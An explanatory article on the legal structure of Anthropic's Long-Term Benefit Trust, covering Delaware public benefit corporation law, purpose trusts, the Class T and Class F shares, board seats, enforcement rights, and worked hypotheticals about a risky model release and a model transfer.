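# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: its legal form, its Class T stock and its mandate

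## Why Anthropic added a trust to a public benefit corporation

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware trust that holds the only share of Class T stock in Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI models. The share pays its holder nothing and carries no vote on most stockholder business, but it lets the trust elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of Anthropic's board. For one of those seats, the trust also needs a board committee's consent. Up to five trustees decide how to use the share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, the trustees should be independent people with no financial interest in the company, and the trust exists to help ensure that Anthropic balances its goals responsibly. The trustees do not run Anthropic and cannot order it to release a model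 or hold one back.

Anthropic's stock began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed, with investors buying 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Those investors have no vote in electing most of the board.

### What stockholders can do to a board

Anthropic, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's rules apply to it. Stockholders own a corporation's stock, but under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board of directors manages its business. In practice, the board picks and oversees the chief executive, who hires everyone else. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Loyalty means, roughly, that directors may not put their own interests first, and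 care means that they must inform themselves before they decide.

Stockholders elect the directors and can sue those who breach their duties. The holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it also described a less direct pressure on directors. Companies often pay them in stock, so their personal wealth rises and falls with the share price.

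A corporation's certificate of incorporation, or charter, can create several classes of stock with different rights. Section 141 allows the charter to give one class the right to elect particular directors, and only that class can then remove those directors without cause. Venture investors routinely use this arrangement to get a seat on a start-up's board. Anthropic used it to create a class of stock whose only holder is a trust.

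In a trust, trustees hold property under legal duties about what they do with it. They usually owe those duties to beneficiaries. For example, if a parent leaves money in trust for a child and the trustees spend it on themselves, the child can take them to court. Anthropic's trust has a stated purpose instead of beneficiaries. Its main property is the Class T share, so the trustees' duties are mostly about how to vote.

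### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation before it had a trust. Delaware created this form in 2013 and made it easier for existing companies to adopt in 2020, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines it as a for-profit corporation that intends to produce a public benefit, and requires its charter to name at least one specific benefit. Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Section 365 requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter.

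Directors of an ordinary corporation can also help workers and neighbors, but only as a means of making stockholders better off. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), by the Associated Press reporter Barbara Ortutay, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter. The bid was so far above what the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that, according to Gadinis, rejecting it would have breached the directors' duties to stockholders, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have weighed such doubts against the money.

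The example is somewhat cleaner than the law. The rule behind it comes from a 1986 case, *Revlon*, and it applies to directors who are selling control of a company: they must seek the best price reasonably available. Whether they have to sell in the first place is a separate question. But on the sale itself Gadinis's contrast now has a court behind it. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to put price above everything else, because the statute has them weigh other interests against it. This was the first Delaware decision on what such directors owe, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. (Amy Simmerman also helped to design Anthropic's trust.)

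Under section 367, only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. In a private company, the stockholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they must own 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Going public therefore lowered the threshold at Anthropic from roughly $19 billion worth of stock, based on the company's $965 billion valuation in May 2026, to $2 million worth, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price.

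Winning such a suit is harder than bringing it. Under section 365, a director's balancing decision satisfies the director's duties if the director was properly informed, had no personal stake in the outcome, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Cook treated that last condition as a question of waste, which in Delaware means that the company got essentially nothing for what it gave. The facts of the case show how much discretion this leaves directors. MPower, a lender to international students, needed cash within days. Two of its existing lenders offered $20 million on terms that would raise their holding from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. The price was $2.25 a share, down from $15.50 in the last financing round. Other stockholders, who held nearly 30% of the common stock, sued the committee of directors who approved the deal, and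 lost before trial. Cook held that a plaintiff has to address all three interests, and these stockholders had complained that the committee should have looked harder for a better price without alleging that it failed to inform itself about the students or the mission.

It is telling, too, what the MPower stockholders were angry about. They sued because the deal diluted them. The people with the right to enforce the balance are the people with money in the company, and it would be odd to expect them to sue often because a board had been too generous to stockholders. Nobody else can step in, since section 365 also makes clear that directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit. (Cook did leave open whether courts should apply a stricter test of reasonableness when a public benefit corporation sells control, so boards may yet face harder questions in that setting.)

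The statute does require the company to give stockholders a statement, at least every two years, of its public benefit goals, how it measures them and its progress. In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish an account every year. Stockholders who dislike what they read can still only vote, sell their shares or sue.

### Anthropic's case for a different kind of stockholder

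The trust is meant to fill this gap. Anthropic's 2023 argument for it starts with externalities, the costs or benefits that a deal between two parties creates for someone who never agreed to it, such as the harm from pollution. Customers, workers and suppliers can, at least in principle, negotiate contracts that reflect how a company affects them, but the general public has no contract with the company. The more a company affects people who have no contract with it, the less reason there is to expect a board that answers to stockholders to look after them.

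The next premise is that AI may have larger effects of this kind than anything before it. Anthropic lists national security risks, economic disruption and "fundamental threats to humanity," as well as enormous benefits to safety and health. For example, a company might have to decide whether to release a model that would make its customers more productive but would also make it easier to attack a power grid. The company would earn money from those customers, while the households on the grid would have no say in the decision.

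As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has directors who can consider the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance those interests, although section 365 uses "shall" and the company's 2026 filing uses "required." Because the duty is so hard to enforce, "permits" is a reasonable description of how it works in practice. But directors can also give those interests very little weight, and only stockholders have the means to hold them to account, including the power to remove them.

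Anthropic therefore concluded that it needed a stockholder with the usual power over directors but not the usual reason to care about the share price. This solution has the advantage of requiring little change to the law, because the trust acts by voting. Nobody outside the company gains a right to sue, and no court has to put a dollar value on a safety test. Gadinis (2026) describes directors elected by a trust as largely shielded from market pressure, but he doubts that this is enough without good monitoring of what the company does.

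The argument shows that the people who suffer the side effects have no power over the board, but it doesn't follow that trustees will give them any. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees choose their successors, so the households on the grid have no more say over the trust than they had over the directors. They do get a few trustees whose job is to consider their interests. That may help them a good deal, but it depends on who the trustees are.

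Anthropic also wrote that public benefit and commercial success don't conflict in most day-to-day decisions and often help each other, because safety research needs frontier models, which take money to build. It intended the trust for extreme events and did not expect it to interfere in ordinary strategy. One purpose was to make sure that the company's leaders have a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks even when being first to market would be more profitable. Stockholders would also have the most to lose from caution in such cases. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly."

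An obvious objection is that this is the job of governments. We keep rivers clean through laws that limit what every chemical company can do, not by relying on each board's conscience. A trust applies only to the company that created it, and a company that holds back alone may lose ground to rivals that don't (Kreps mentions competition from China).

Anthropic said it added the trust because the technology was moving so fast that the laws and social norms that restrain other hazardous industries "have yet to catch up with AI." *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written in October 2023 by the company's outside counsel, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives the same reason when describing the founders' motives. This reason supports having a trust while the law is missing or weak, but not preferring a trust to a law. Anthropic seems to agree, since one of the five goals in its *Public Benefit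 Report* is that AI safety should become "a universal practice backstopped by law."

### From committee to trust, 2021 to 2023

Anthropic had the idea for the trust soon after the company was founded. It wrote an early version, called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee," into the investment documents for its Series A, a 2021 round of stock sales to investors. The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023, which left about two years to look for candidates and rework the legal design, partly by "red teaming" it, or having people deliberately try to break it.

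The lawyers who helped with the trust were John Morley of Yale Law School, David Berger, Amy Simmerman and others at the firm Wilson Sonsini, and Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and Ethical Compass Advisors. Several facts about the early trust come from an account that Morley and colleagues published. The account is well informed but not neutral, because they were the company's own counsel.

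When the Series C round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T stock and gave it to the trust. The same amendments gave investors in that round and later ones a board seat. The trust would select one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money, and would reach a majority within four years at the latest. Anthropic said it went slowly because it wanted room to correct an untried structure and suspected that a young company works better with fewer people to consult.

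Anthropic publicly announced the trust in September 2023 and introduced five trustees, whom its board had chosen after a year of searching and interviews: Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative (as chair), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and declined to recommend it to others yet. It also allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the arrangement over the trustees' objections.

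## A trust with a purpose in place of beneficiaries

Lawyers call a trust like Anthropic's, with a stated purpose and no beneficiaries, a purpose trust. English and American courts traditionally refused to uphold such trusts unless the purpose was charitable, because without a beneficiary nobody could sue the trustees. If someone leaves money in trust to promote chess and the trustees spend it on a holiday, no particular person has lost anything.

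The best-known case is *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, an English decision from 1804. A woman had left property to the bishop to spend on whatever benevolent and liberal purposes he most approved of. The judge held that the trust failed because its purposes were too vague for a court to supervise and there was nobody in whose favor a court could order the bishop to carry it out.

Charitable trusts, such as a fund that relieves poverty or runs a school, avoid the problem because the attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. But a charitable trust's purpose must be wholly charitable, and the purpose of Anthropic's trust probably isn't, since it includes stockholders' financial interests. The company therefore needed a trust that was neither private nor charitable, which meant the attorney general would not police it.

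Delaware law allows a trust to have a purpose in place of beneficiaries. The relevant subchapter of its code was headed "Cemeteries" until the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act Amending Titles 10 and 12 of the Delaware Code* renamed it "Trusts for Cemeteries and Other Noncharitable Purposes." Section 3556 of title 12, in the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), makes a trust valid for any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment," even if the purpose isn't charitable and the trust has no identifiable beneficiary. It also addresses the old objection that such a trust has nobody to enforce it. The trust's terms can appoint someone to do so, and if there is no such person, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for corporate and trust disputes, can appoint one.

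In 2023 Anthropic described its trust as a purpose trust "under the common law of Delaware," although the common law was the obstacle that section 3556 removed. The company's outside counsel, Morley and colleagues, also call it a common law trust while citing the statute. The label is consistent with the statute if "common law" refers to how the trust was created. Delaware also has statutory trusts, which are business entities that people form by filing a certificate with the state. A common law trust needs no certificate. It is created when someone transfers property to trustees who agree to hold it on certain terms, and judge-made law governs most of the trustees' duties. On this reading, Anthropic's trust is an ordinary common law trust, except that section 3556 exempts it from the one rule that would have made it void.

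### What the trustees must do

According to Anthropic's 2023 announcement, the trustees have to use the trust's powers to "ensure" that the company balances three things responsibly: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance the same three things.

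The wording varies slightly between documents. Anthropic wrote in its registration statement that it created the trust to "help ensure" responsible balancing. This is more realistic than "ensure," since the trustees elect directors and don't run the company. The binding wording is in the trust agreement. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a blog post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reported that the agreement was not public in early October 2026.

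None of these versions requires the trustees to make Anthropic as safe as possible. The safest course for one company might be to stop building frontier models, which would leave its stockholders with very little. The trustees also don't have to ensure that stockholders earn a return. Morley and colleagues come closest to suggesting such a duty when they write that trustees must ensure the company "combines its pursuit of profit" with its mission, but a company can pursue profit without making any. Stockholders' financial interests are one of three things the board has to weigh, and it could weigh them responsibly even in a year of heavy losses.

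The mandate also leaves the balancing to the directors. The trustees judge whether the directors did it responsibly. The registration statement, in a passage that Ortutay quotes, describes the trustees as independent enough "to ensure we are striking this balance appropriately," where "we" is the company. So a trustee might accept a decision he or she would not have made.

### A profitable model with a small chance of disaster

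Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that it expects to earn $10 billion in its first year. Its testers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use the model to cause a disaster that kills a million people. Six more months of work would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 but cost $6 billion in lost sales. The board wants to release the model now.

Under the mandate, the trustees may not accept this on the ground that only earnings matter. They also may not remove directors on the ground that no risk is ever acceptable, because that would disregard the stockholders' interests. Nor could they use their votes for an unrelated purpose, such as helping a charity that one of them runs. Under the current section 3556, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, trustees may apply the trust's property only to its intended use, and the main property here is a voting share.

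If the board never looked at the testers' estimate, the mandate clearly permits the trustees to replace directors they elected. That case resembles Anthropic's 2023 example of testing for catastrophic risks. The trustees could also keep directors who had chosen the delay, even though the delay cost stockholders $6 billion.

The trustees have a harder decision when the board has studied the estimate carefully and still wants to release. One approach is to multiply the chance of the disaster by the number of deaths. Releasing now means 1,000 expected deaths and releasing in six months means 100, so the delay saves 900 lives on average. If the trustees value a life at $10 million, roughly as American regulators do, the delay is worth $9 billion and costs $6 billion, so the board has struck a bad balance. But if both of the testers' estimates are twice as high as they should be, the delay saves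 only 450 lives, worth $4.5 billion, and the board was right.

The mandate doesn't require this arithmetic, set the value of a life or specify how confident the testers must be. The calculation should also include any lives the model might save during those six months, for example by speeding up medical research. The phrase "long-term benefit of humanity" suggests that a disaster from which humanity could never recover should count for much more than the immediate deaths, but the trustees decide how much more. The mandate rules out some reasons for a decision but permits nearly all decisions, so two conscientious trustees could disagree about this release while both following it.

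### Who measures the benefit

This freedom has drawn criticism. In November 2026, just before Anthropic's stock began trading, experts told Ortutay that the company's structure gives it wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Public benefit is harder to measure than profit in any company, but Sarah Kreps of Cornell thought the problem was worse in AI because people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and might not ask the right questions about it.

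Anthropic largely sets the standards by which it is judged. In the foreword to its 2026 report on public benefit, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that the report "lays out how we define success" against the charter. Anthropic chose five goals: making AI safety a universal practice backed by law, solving the technical problems of safety, strengthening democracy and global stability, expanding prosperity, and ensuring that everyone shares in AI's benefits.

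These goals can conflict. The democracy goal includes keeping democracies in the lead in AI, which is a reason to move fast, while avoiding severe and irreversible harm may be a reason to go slowly. A company can justify either pace by choosing which goal to stress.

Most of the evidence in Anthropic's foreword is about good things people have done with Claude. Cyberdefenders used it to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and an aid team in Burkina Faso used it to build dashboards that revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. These benefits are substantial, but they are not evidence of whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in ten. The report ends with a commentary from the trust, so the trustees can disagree in public, though in a document that the company publishes.

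There is still a good case for broad wording. Suppose the trust's terms had banned any release with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Nobody can measure such a chance the way an accountant measures profit. The number would come from the company's own testers, who would be under pressure to report one just under the limit. The people who drafted the terms in 2023 also couldn't have known which dangers would matter most a few years later. And trustees mainly choose directors, a task for which a formula isn't much help.

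The trust's purpose is broad, which makes it vague in the way that bothered the judge in 1804. A court can tell whether a trustee took a bribe, but it will find it much harder to tell whether a trustee gave humanity's long-term benefit too little weight.

### Who can take the trustees to court

Morley and colleagues report that the trust agreement gives the power to enforce the trust to the company and to any group of stockholders who have held a large enough percentage of the company's equity for long enough. They don't give the percentage or the period.

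They cite section 3556(c) as the authority for this. Delaware has since rewritten the section, in what the wealth manager Northern Trust calls the Trust Act 2025, and the rule is now in paragraph (3). The bill aimed to bring Delaware into line with modern purpose trust statutes elsewhere, according to its synopsis on Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation. The new text uses "enforcer" for someone whom the trust's terms or the Court of Chancery appoint to enforce a purpose trust. Unless the terms provide otherwise, an enforcer is a fiduciary, which roughly means they must act for the trust's purpose and not for private gain.

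That default could matter a good deal at Anthropic, because an investment fund that sued as a fiduciary would need grounds beyond its own financial losses. However, the trust agreement may opt out of the default, and it isn't clear that stockholders with a right to sue count as enforcers. The statute also allows a trust's terms to give the right of enforcement to "some other person."

A member of the public almost certainly can't sue the trustees. By default, someone with an interest in a trust's purpose can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint or remove an enforcer, but "a general public interest" isn't enough. When a purpose concerns all of humanity, nearly everyone's interest in it looks general. Perhaps a town could argue that an Anthropic model had harmed it in particular, and that the trustees must therefore consider its interests. Even if the town won, it would get only a new enforcer,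 who might not take up its complaint. The trust's terms can also prevent this by giving certain parties the exclusive right to enforce.

When the lawyers' account came out, some readers feared that the enforcement clause was a loophole through which the company or its large investors could overrule trustees they disagreed with. On its face, it isn't. Someone who enforces a trust asks a court to hold the trustees to its terms, so there has to be a breach. Judges generally don't substitute their own view for a trustee's discretion unless the trustee acted dishonestly or beyond all reason. With a mandate as wide as this one, stockholders who merely thought the trustees too cautious ought to lose. (A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without proving any breach, which is a more serious threat to the trustees.)

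The clause shares a weakness with the directors' balancing duty, because the people with a right to sue mostly have money in the company. In the earlier example of the model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, if the trustees removed directors to force the delay, stockholders who lost $6 billion would have a motive to sue. If the trustees did nothing while the board released the model without reading the estimate, the only possible plaintiffs would be the company, under that same board, and stockholders who expected to profit from the release. Some of those stockholders might worry that a disaster would ruin the company, but on the whole the threat of a lawsuit gives trustees a reason to be less careful.

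### Keeping trustees independent and informed

If courts can't do much to make trustees balance well, a lot depends on who the trustees are and what they know. When it appointed the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees are independent of its management and investors and hold no equity in the company. The part of the registration statement that Ortutay quotes is slightly more guarded, saying that the trust's arrangements are "designed to minimize" the trustees' exposure to Anthropic's financial performance.

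A ban on owning stock doesn't cover every financial interest. In August 2026 the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). This doesn't imply that Cuéllar did anything wrong, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. A waiting period between the two roles would weaken that reason.

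Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors. Morley and colleagues compare this to the board of a nonprofit hospital, and say the short terms are meant to make trustees reevaluate one another often. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but they don't have to follow them. Still, short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who has become inconvenient, and the company is consulted on each replacement. A longer term would better protect a lone dissenter, but it would also keep a bad trustee in place for longer.

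The trustees also have a contract with Anthropic that lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for reasons that include protecting customers' confidential information and avoiding expense or effort that is clearly unreasonable and "manifestly exceeds the benefit" to the trust. These exceptions are fairly narrow, if the ones counsel mentioned are typical. In the example of the risky model, the company could black out customers' names in the testers' report, but would have little ground to withhold the report because it was embarrassing. The trustees would, however, need to know that the report existed before they could ask for it. The company must also give the trust advance notice of certain major actions. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that going public should help here, because investors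 will ask Anthropic many questions and the company will want to answer them to earn their confidence.

Besides its voting trustees, the trust has an administrative trustee, a trust institution in Delaware. This trustee has narrow powers, and its role is to ensure that Delaware's courts have jurisdiction over the trust and that Delaware law applies. The voting trustees can live anywhere, so without a Delaware trustee a dispute could begin with an argument about which state's law governs the trust, which some states might not recognize.

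As of October 21, 2026, the voting trustees were Neil Buddy Shah (the chair), Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, Bernanke and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat vacant. Only Shah remains from the original five. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The mandate's emphasis on balance supports that reading, and so does the membership. The four trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics, and none of them made a career in AI safety research, unlike the former trustee Paul Christiano. Anthropic's registration statement lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have, so an AI safety expert would be a natural choice for the vacant seat.

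## What the Class T share can and cannot do

If the trustees conclude that Anthropic is balancing its goals badly, their main remedy is to change who sits on the board. The Class T share lets the trust elect four of the seven directors and, with one exception, remove them at will.

### Electing and removing directors

Only the trust votes on the Class T seats, so its choice for a seat would prevail even if every other stockholder wanted someone else.

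But the trustees can't tell a director how to vote. Directors owe their duties to the corporation, and one who simply took orders from the trust would be neglecting those duties. The trustees instead have to pick directors whose judgment they trust and replace those who disappoint them. Because directors know they can be replaced, they will probably take the trustees' views seriously.

In its registration statement, Anthropic describes the Class T directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which means a majority of seats, filled or empty. On that wording, the company couldn't reduce the trust to a minority by adding two seats for other stockholders to fill, because the trust would get five seats on a board of nine. But an empty trust seat counts toward the trust's majority even though it casts no vote.

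The exception is one "designated" director among the four. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a TechCrunch article, when the trust chooses this director, or wants to remove the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), citing the final prospectus, also reports that one of the four seats needs an additional approval.

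The trust can fill only three of the seven board seats on its own, one short of a majority. Anthropic's co-founders can fill another three through their Class F share. If the two groups of directors disagree, the designated director has the deciding vote, and the trust needs either the committee or the employees to accept its choice for that seat.

A "Voting Agreement" mentioned in the pre-offering charter may also limit the trust, which is apparently a party to it. The agreement wasn't public in early October 2026, but loops points out that it could bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

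### Notice is not a veto

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described a right to advance notice of key board actions that might materially affect the company's business or organization. In the charter that loops read, which Anthropic had amended in September 2026, the actions requiring notice included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares.

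The trust has a right to notice rather than a veto. Anthropic has to tell the trust in advance but can then proceed over its objections, unless the directors stop it.

In a *Wall Street Journal* article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Theo Francis described stronger powers, writing that the trust has the authority to fill the board and block important decisions. Neither Morley and colleagues, who helped draft the arrangement, nor loops describes a general power to block. Anthropic's registration statement also says that Class T stock has no vote on matters submitted to stockholders generally, apart from electing and removing directors.

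"Block" is most likely shorthand for what the trust can do through its directors, since a board majority can stop almost anything. The charter, as its readers describe it, gives the trust notice and no general veto. But Francis also reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the rules governing the trust, and a private agreement could contain a veto that the charter lacks.

### No money, and no easy way to sell

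In 2023, Morley and colleagues called the financial claim of the Class T shares "very small" because the shares were few and had limited economic rights. According to the registration statement, the stock now has no economic rights. It pays no dividends, and the trust would get nothing for it if another company bought Anthropic.

No one can get rich by selling the trust's Class T share, as holders of ordinary shares can. For example, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, exercised options on November 27, 2026, and sold the resulting 830,000 Class A shares for about $75 million, based on the prices in Rao's *SEC Form 4* (2026).

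On September 17, 2026, a 1-for-1,000 reverse split turned the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The split did not change the trust's power, because the trust still holds the whole class, and the class elects the same number of directors however many shares it contains.

Only the trust may hold Class T stock, which has no expiry date. The pre-offering charter exempted the Voting Agreement from counting as a transfer of the stock, which suggests that it otherwise defined transfers broadly. It also allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary common stock, but only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes consented. The trust could therefore veto a conversion, although stockholders may still be able to change the trust itself under the trust agreement.

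### From one seat in five to four in seven

In 2024 the trust still elected only one of five directors. A comment under the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* dated the trust's second seat to July of that year.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another LessWrong post, quotes one of the fundraising milestones for further seats, $6 billion in total funds raised. The milestone counted as reached when the board determined that the company had raised this amount, so the directors had some influence over when the trust gained power over them. Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, according to a search result in the post. The four-year limit in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* ran until 2027.

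The board has since grown to seven seats. According to Zinner, the trust gained the right to elect four of them in February 2026, about a year before the deadline. The trust's planned majority of three to two thus became four to three. Under either split, the directors it elects can outvote the others only if they all vote together.

The offering also changed who elects the other three directors:

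| Directors in October 2026 | Who elected them before the offering | Who elects the seats now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy | The trust | The trust, with extra approval for one seat |
| Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Common stockholders | Class A and Class F stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred stockholders | Class A and Class F stockholders |

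Preferred stockholders, mostly the investors who had funded Anthropic while it was private, used to have their own director. The co-founders can now outvote everyone else on who fills that seat.

### Three against three

The director Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, leaving the seat vacant. It was still empty in late October, and no appointment has been reported since.

Suppose the six remaining directors vote on whether to release a model. The three whom the trust elected vote no, and Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi vote yes. A tied motion would normally fail, but the pre-offering charter lets the chief executive break ties if he is also a director and has no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, so Anthropic releases the model. If the trust had filled its fourth seat with someone who agreed with the other three directors it elected, the vote would have been 4–3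 against.

Real directors may not divide this neatly. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan don't have to agree with one another or with the trustees, and a co-founder might well vote for caution.

The tie-break is less useful to Dario Amodei in a vote on his own dismissal. If he did not take part, the three directors elected by the trust could outvote the other two.

It isn't clear whether the tie-break survived the offering. If it did, the vacancy lets the chief executive decide whenever the board splits evenly. If it didn't, the trust's three directors can together defeat any proposal that needs the board's approval, but they can't pass one of their own. The trustees can solve the problem under either rule by filling the seat, and loops urged them to do so soon.

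### The co-founders' Class F share

The single Class F share belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It has no economic rights, but it carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%.

If there were 1,000 votes in total, the Class F share would have 501 and the Class A shares would have 499. Even if every Class A holder voted against the co-founders' candidate for the board, the candidate would win. Issuing more Class A shares wouldn't change this, because it would only divide the same 499 votes among more shares. Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote."

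The co-founders needed a special share because they own fairly little of the company. The Information revealed the plan before the filing, in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, and reported that they had never had extra votes before and that their stakes were small by the standards of technology founders. According to Lichtenberg, each has about 240 million Class A shares, and 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. Each co-founder therefore owns roughly 1.4% of it, and the seven together own about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing any of the Class F votes.

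A majority of the co-founders decides how to use the share, so four people who together own less than 6% of Anthropic can control every general vote. If no majority forms, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A holders split 60–40, for example, the 501 Class F votes do too, and the result is the same as if the Class F share didn't exist. With seven co-founders, a yes-or-no question can end without a majority only if someone abstains, but that outcome becomes more likely after a co-founder leaves.

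The Class F share ends once the number of co-founders at Anthropic has been below three for 90 days. The other stockholders will then control the general vote, while the trust will still elect its four directors. Mowshowitz expects the co-founders to run Anthropic until then and the trust to run it afterward. That seems roughly right about the votes, although the designated seat will still need its extra approval.

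Large investors have little voting power in this system. Zinner puts Google's and Amazon's holdings at 13.4% and 14.6% of the stock just after the offering, but these are Class N shares, which have no general vote. In the 2024 LessWrong discussion, one commenter assumed that the two companies must have more power than the trust or the employees, because otherwise they wouldn't have invested. The commenter may still be right about influence through contracts. Anthropic's suppliers, many of which are also stockholders, have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner adds that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

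### Why Anthropic is a "controlled company"

Nasdaq requires most listed companies to give independent directors certain roles. It exempts a "controlled company," in which one person or group holds more than half of the voting power to elect directors.

*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article by Jeffrey Dastin and Ross Kerber carried by KSL, attributes Anthropic's exempt status to the trust's power over the board. The co-founders' 50.1% doesn't explain the exemption, because their share controls only three seats. Under the exemption, Anthropic doesn't need an independent nominating and governance committee, and it has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

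The trust's control of most board seats has the rather odd result that a co-founder may sit on the committee that can refuse the trust's choice for one of those seats. Amodei is one member and may not have the deciding vote, but a committee of only independent directors would have been a more neutral check on the trust.

### The trust objects to a model transfer

Suppose Anthropic's managers plan to copy a powerful new model to a foreign partner's servers. The model is capable enough to trigger the notice requirement, assuming the new charter kept that requirement, and the company tells the trust 30 days in advance. (The 30 days are invented, since neither Morley and colleagues nor loops gives the real period.) The trustees think the partner's security is too weak and someone could steal the model.

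The trustees can ask for the security assessment and raise their concerns with the directors. They can also fill the vacant board seat and replace Class T directors who support the transfer. They can't forbid the transfer or give orders to the engineers who will carry it out. If stockholders voted on the transfer, the Class T share would have no vote.

Only the directors can make the company stop. They could cancel the transfer, postpone it or insist on better security first. If the chief executive ignored them, they could dismiss him.

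Even if a board dismisses a chief executive, the dismissal may not last. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recalls that OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had fired him left. Anthropic's investors have fewer votes to threaten a board with, but its employees could also threaten to leave.

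Suppose the trust's three directors oppose the transfer and the other three support it. If the transfer needs the board's approval, a tie stops it, unless the chief executive still has the tie-breaking vote. If the managers can make the transfer without asking the board, its opponents need a majority to pass a motion against it. A fourth opponent would be enough to stop the transfer in both cases, so the trustees should fill the vacancy.

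If one of the trust's own directors favored the transfer, the board would stand at 4–2 for it. The trust would then have to replace that director as well as fill the empty seat to produce a 4–3 majority against.

All of this takes time. The trustees have to study the assessment and agree on what to do, and with only four in office, they could split two to two. They then have to find a qualified person willing to join the board during a dispute. Between May and late October, they hadn't filled the seat even though there was no dispute. If the vacancy is the designated seat, the nominating committee can refuse the candidate, and Anthropic would have to organize a vote of its employees. A new director also has a duty to become informed before voting.

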